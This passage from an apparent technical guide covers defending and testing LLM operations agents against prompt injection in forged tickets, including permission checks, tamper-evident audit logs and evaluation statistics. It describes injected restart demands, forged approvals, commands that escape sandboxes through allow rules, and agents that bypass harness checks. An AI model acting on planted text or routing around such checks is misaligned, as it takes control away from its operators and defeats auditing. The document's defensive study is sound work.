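Choosing tools by relevance gave no protection, because a dangerous tool often seems relevant. Seven real models gave the same results as the simulated agent for the last two methods. But this agreement is weak evidence about the models, since the 25% is exactly the share of tasks that Iyer and Babu built with a risky shortcut. They also wrote the attacks and risk labels. When they let planted text forge the facts in α, attacks succeeded 25% of the time even with authorisation checks. The facts in α therefore need a trusted source,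 just as approval records do.

For an operations agent, this route is often as hard to know in advance as T_q, the minimal set of actions. The agent also needs to see much of the system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a deployment in which agents that could see too little made decisions from incomplete information. A team would do better to hide the tools that make changes and leave read-only tools visible, except those that expose secrets.

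The remaining tools may still differ in power. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the 544 scenarios that Yang and colleagues had built, in which narrow tools fail once and then work. They added a note to each tool's description, stating the tool's type of access and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The notes reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but notes about response times did not reduce it.

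On most of the eight models, the notes alone mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the narrow ones. Combining the notes with an instruction to prefer low-privilege tools worked better. In the best case, the share of scenarios completed without any powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nothing enforced the notes, so they can reduce unnecessary use of permitted tools but can't replace a permission check.

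Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, measure how much unnecessary power a defence leaves available. For each task, they generate a set C of calls that the task doesn't need, and ask the defence whether it would allow them, even if no agent ever proposed them. Each call c has a weight w(c), from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or moves money. The defence's *leakage* is

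(sum of w(c) over the calls in C that it allows) / (sum of w(c) over all calls in C).

An attack test can miss this power if the agent happens to ignore the planted text. Sharma and colleagues compared five defences on AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Two of them differed in leakage by less than 0.009, but the one with less leakage completed a share of harmless tasks that was 37 percentage points higher. Tighter permissions therefore don't always make an agent less useful.

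### Records the agent cannot alter

If "db" restarts despite all this, the team has to find out how it happened. The tool call doesn't record why the model made it, so the harness has to log what the model had read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a record for every step at which information enters or leaves the model's input, the agent's memory or the outside world. For an action, the record includes the arguments, the time, the sources of the text in the input, the approval used and how often the agent has already used that approval.

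The harness writes these records to a store that the agent can't modify, and links them in a *hash chain*. If r_i is the i-th record and H a function that computes a short fingerprint, then

h_i = H(r_i, h_{i−1}).

Each fingerprint depends on the one before it, so changing an old record makes the later fingerprints wrong. Someone who could rewrite the whole store could recompute every fingerprint, so the store must be out of the agent's reach, and some systems also sign the records.

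Shah and Kathrotia simulated 240 runs and planted a fault in half of them, such as an injected instruction or an approval reused after a rollback. A log of only the tool calls detected 16.7% of the faults, the full records detected 98.3%, and neither raised false alarms. They designed the records to cover these kinds of fault, so the 98.3% may not hold for real incidents. For most kinds of record, the basic logging and checks took about 12 to 22 millionths of a second, and a thousand records would take up about half a megabyte, but the checks for paraphrased instructions require an extra model call.

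For the restart of "db", the records would show that the agent read the forged ticket before it proposed the command, and that the faulty whitelist entry let the command through. They can't prove that the ticket caused the proposal. But the team can correct the entry, revoke any credentials the agent may have exposed, and search for other runs in which the agent read the same ticket.

The harness can't record an action that bypasses it. Shah and Kathrotia list unlogged routes and attackers who flood the log as open problems, and they don't attempt to cover a compromised harness. The server's own log can help if the agent has its own account, because the agent's commands then appear separately from the engineers' commands. If that log shows the agent restarting "db" and the harness has no matching record, the agent has probably found a way around the check. By then the restart has happened,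 and the team can only close that route before the agent uses it again.

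## How can a team test that the defence holds?

Suppose the example team has corrected the faulty whitelist entry and wants to know whether "db" is now safe from forged tickets. It has two claims to test. The first is that the permission check refuses every call that is neither on the whitelist nor covered by an approval record. The check is code, so it gives the same result whenever it receives the same call and records. The second claim is that the agent rarely proposes a forbidden call. This is a statistical claim about one model with one prompt and one set of tools, so the team has to measure it again whenever any of these changes.

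*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) treats these as different kinds of guarantee, and they need different tests. Forged tickets alone don't test the check well, because if the model doesn't act on any of them, the check never receives a command it should refuse.

### Tests for the check

The team can test the check without a model by having a script propose the calls. Typed actions make this easy. If the harness has actions for reading status, reading logs, restarting, stopping and reconfiguring, and each can apply to "web" or "db", there are ten possible calls. If the whitelist permits five of them, the tests should confirm that the harness runs those five and refuses the rest. Further tests can cover malformed calls, unknown service names, a missing whitelist file, and approvals that have expired or already been used. The script can also propose "restart db" after several hundred different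 tickets. The decision should be the same each time, since the check doesn't use the ticket's text.

Free-form commands can take too many forms to list, so the team has to compare how the checker and the shell interpret them. Li sends each command to an unmodified checker and, separately, to a real shell in an isolated container. Monitors record which programs start and which files change, and Li compares these effects with the checker's decision. Li doesn't count commands that have no forbidden effect, because refusing a broken command would make the checker look safer than it is. Of 3,000 automatically generated variations, 2,685 counted.

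Li tested the checkers of eight coding agents this way. Each permitted between 9 and 47 of the 55 commands that misuse ordinary inspection tools. A team also has to test its layers together. The read-only sandbox in OpenAI's Codex, one of the eight agents, prevented lasting file changes in all 55 cases when tested alone. But Codex ran a command outside the sandbox when it matched an allow rule, and 39 of the 55 did.

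The team should also check what happened on the server, because the harness logs only the calls that pass through it. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test defences at the tool call and miss effects that an agent causes indirectly, for example through a second program. In its own evaluation, which included such effects, three defences at the tool call or prompt level detected 34% to 40% of violations, while *ActPlane*'s operating-system monitor detected 77.2%. For the example team, the simplest check is whether the start time of "db" has changed.

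### A test plan for the agent

Bilal and colleagues propose a four-step protocol for testing the security of operations agents. The example team could apply it as follows:

1. **State what is permitted.** The team writes down the whitelist, the rules for approvals and the operations that count as forbidden.
2. **State which text an outsider can influence.** Here, this is the tickets and parts of the logs. The whitelist and the approval records are outside an attacker's reach, and the results depend on that assumption.
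3. **Run clean and manipulated versions of the same incidents.** The fault and the telemetry stay the same, so any difference in behaviour comes from the manipulation or from chance.
4. **Report task results and security results together.**

The first step needs care because the measured rate of violations can depend on how the team reads the policy. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested customer-service agents under an airline's written policy, which required the customer's confirmation before a change. The rule could mean one confirmation per change or one for a whole batch. Without any defence, 66.3% of changes broke the policy under the first reading and 36.8% under the second.

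For the third step, the team could prepare four versions of each incident:

| Version | Ticket | Approval record | Correct behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Describes the fault | None | Repair "web" if that is the cause, otherwise report |
| Open demand | Adds an order to ignore the whitelist and restart "db" | None | "db" keeps running |
| Forged approval | Adds a claim that the manager has approved a restart of "db" | None | "db" keeps running |
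| Genuine approval | Same text as the forged version | Valid for one restart of "db" | "db" restarts once |

The last two versions differ only in the approval record, so a defence can't get both right by judging the ticket's wording. The genuine approvals, like those in the benchmark from Shayoni and colleagues, prevent a defence that blocks everything from scoring well.

Some clean incidents should include missing telemetry, an outdated runbook or a restart of "web" that times out, because agents overstep even without an attacker. Bilal and colleagues also recommend running the same agent without the defence for comparison. The team should do this only in a test environment.

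### Five measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
| --- | --- |
| Forbidden calls proposed | Runs in which the model proposed at least one forbidden call, divided by all runs |
| Forbidden calls executed | Runs in which a forbidden operation took effect, divided by all runs |
| Legitimate calls blocked | Legitimate calls that the harness refused, divided by all legitimate calls proposed |
| Tasks completed | Runs in which the agent made the right repair or gave the right diagnosis, divided by all runs |
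| Time added | Duration with the defence minus duration without it, for the same incident |

The team should calculate these separately for clean, manipulated and approved incidents, and report the counts as well as the percentages.

**Proposed and executed calls** need separate figures because proposed calls depend mainly on the model, while executed calls also depend on the check. In Li's trials with real products, 12 of 46 attempts to get a harmful command executed failed with one of the two models. In nine of the 12, the model made no tool call. In two, it had wrapped the command in another one, which caused the product to ask for approval. A product's check blocked the intended command only once. Someone who counted only executed commands might credit the checks with stopping all 12 attempts.

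The number of changes the agent executes also matters, because an agent that has stopped working would have few violations. In the airline test, the undefended agent executed 353 changes, 234 of which broke the policy. With a gate, it executed 116, three of which broke it, and the gate refused another 226 attempts. The rate of violations among executed changes therefore fell from 66.3% to 2.6%, partly because the agent changed much less. Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, so the gate had not simply stopped the agent from doing its job.

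An agent can complete its task and still violate the policy. Restarting both "web" and "db" may well fix the fault, so a test that checks only whether the website works again would count the run as a success. In a second set of tests, with a retailer's policy, Yu and colleagues found that 52 of the undefended agent's 239 successful runs contained a violation. They therefore also report *safe completion*, the share of runs that succeed without breaking the policy. The retail gate lowered task success from 52.4% to 50.2% but raised safe completion from 41.0% to 47.8%. Most of that gain disappears if one confirmation can cover a batch of changes.

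The team can estimate **blocked legitimate calls** before deployment by counting how many calls the check would have refused in recordings of successful runs made without it. Yu and colleagues found a rule that would have refused 47 of 49 such calls in a third set of tasks, used for development. The team also needs live runs, because a recording can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. For example, one airline rule would have refused five of six recorded calls because the agent had not asked for a separate confirmation each time, but a live agent can ask again.

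The rate also needs a clear denominator. Shayoni and colleagues divide the number of wrongly blocked proposals by all completed cases, so adding many easy diagnostic incidents lowers the rate even if the harness still blocks every approved change. Dividing by the number of legitimate calls of the same kind avoids this.

**Added time** includes the check itself and any extra steps the agent needs after a refusal. Yu and colleagues' gate takes microseconds per decision, whereas runs took 74% longer on average with their version of a defence that asks a language model to verify each change. In *AgentLTL* (2026), which tests agents on following procedures, blocking a call with a warning typically led to extra tool calls, about six for one model and ten for another. The agents rarely repeated a refused call when the rule concerned the order or number of calls. The delay during an attack also matters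 to an operations team, because an attacker's only aim may be to keep the agent busy while the website is down.

### Two defences with the same safety score

The following figures are invented. Suppose the team tests two whitelists on 400 incidents with manipulated tickets and 200 without. Of the 200 incidents without manipulation, 100 require only a diagnosis, 60 require a restart of "web", and 40 have a genuine approval for a restart of "db". The first whitelist permits only read commands. The second is the example whitelist combined with approval records.

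| Invented results | Read-only whitelist | Example whitelist with approval records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forbidden calls proposed (manipulated incidents) | 46 of 400 | 52 of 400 |
| Forbidden calls executed (manipulated incidents) | 0 of 400 | 0 of 400 |
| Legitimate restarts blocked | 100 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
| Tasks completed (other incidents) | 97 of 200 | 187 of 200 |
| Median time added per incident | 15 seconds | 4 seconds |

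The manipulated incidents alone don't distinguish the two whitelists. Both prevented every forbidden restart, and the difference between 46 and 52 proposals could easily be chance. But with the first whitelist, the agent can't repair anything, so an engineer has to carry out all 100 restarts. The four restarts blocked under the second are also worth investigating, because they might have a common cause, such as approvals that expired before the agent was ready.

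If the team wants an agent that only diagnoses, the first whitelist is the better choice because an attacker can do less with it. The figures measure the drawbacks of each choice, but they don't determine how much autonomy the agent should have.

### What zero failures in 400 runs can show

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval is misleading when a test finds no failures. If p̂ is the observed rate in n runs and z = 1.96, the interval is

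p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

For p̂ = 0, this gives exactly zero with no uncertainty, even after a single run. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses the *Wilson interval* instead, as do Shayoni and colleagues. It contains every true rate p that is compatible with the observed one, in the sense that

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p̂ = 0, squaring both sides and dividing by p gives p ≤ z²(1 − p)/n. Solving for p gives the upper bound

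p ≤ z²/(n + z²).

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 16.1% |
| 80 | 4.6% |
| 240 | 1.6% |
| 381 | just under 1% |
| 3,838 | just under 0.1% |

The team's 400 runs give a bound of 0.95%. Getting below 1% takes at least 381 runs, and each further tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as many. Statistical testing alone therefore requires a very large number of runs for an operation that must almost never happen.

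The formula assumes that the runs are independent, but runs that share a ticket are not. The 240 attack runs of Shayoni and colleagues cover only 80 scenarios, and Shah's 160 runs per model cover only 32 planted texts. If repeated runs always gave the same result, the effective sample sizes would be 80 and 32, and the bounds would be 4.6% and 10.7%. The correct bounds are probably between these and the formula's original bounds. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, allowing for groups of related runs widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of about four.

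That study estimated the effect by resampling whole groups. This doesn't work when a test has no failures, because every resample also has none. A cautious team can instead set n to the number of different incidents. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that ordinary error bars fail in small tests and when results are near 0% or 100%, and that related questions need separate treatment.

### An attacker who adapts

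The bound applies only to new cases drawn in the same way as the tested ones. An attacker looks for a ticket that works rather than choosing one at random from the team's collection. If all 400 tickets are requests to restart "db", the result provides no evidence about a request to change the configuration of "web".

This is an even bigger problem for the check than for the model. A flaw in code causes a failure every time a call reaches it, and only then, so running the check on the same "restart db" call 400 times tests little more than running it once. The team needs the scripted tests because, for the check, the variety of calls matters more than their number.

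Fixed tests can also make defences that rely on recognising attacks look stronger than they are. Shah cites research in which adaptive attacks got past all eight defences tested. The team should therefore have somebody who knows the full whitelist attack the agent in a test environment, free to try again after each refusal. It should report the number of attempts and the time spent separately from the fixed test, since no simple confidence bound applies to a search. Li had several models try to defeat ShellPlan. It let through none of their 207 harmful commands, but Li documents an edge case in how it protects repository metadata when writing is allowed.

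Every attack that leads the model to propose a forbidden call should go into the fixed test set, even if the check blocked it. The team can then run the scripted tests after every change to the harness or the whitelist, and the full set whenever it changes the model or the prompt. Yu and colleagues repeated their airline test with a second model. Without a gate, 86.9% of its changes broke the policy, compared with 66.3% for the first model. If a new model in the example proposes forbidden calls in 30% of manipulated incidents instead of 13%, and the harness still executes none, the check still works. But the team now depends more on the check, and should find out why the new model does worse before deploying it.
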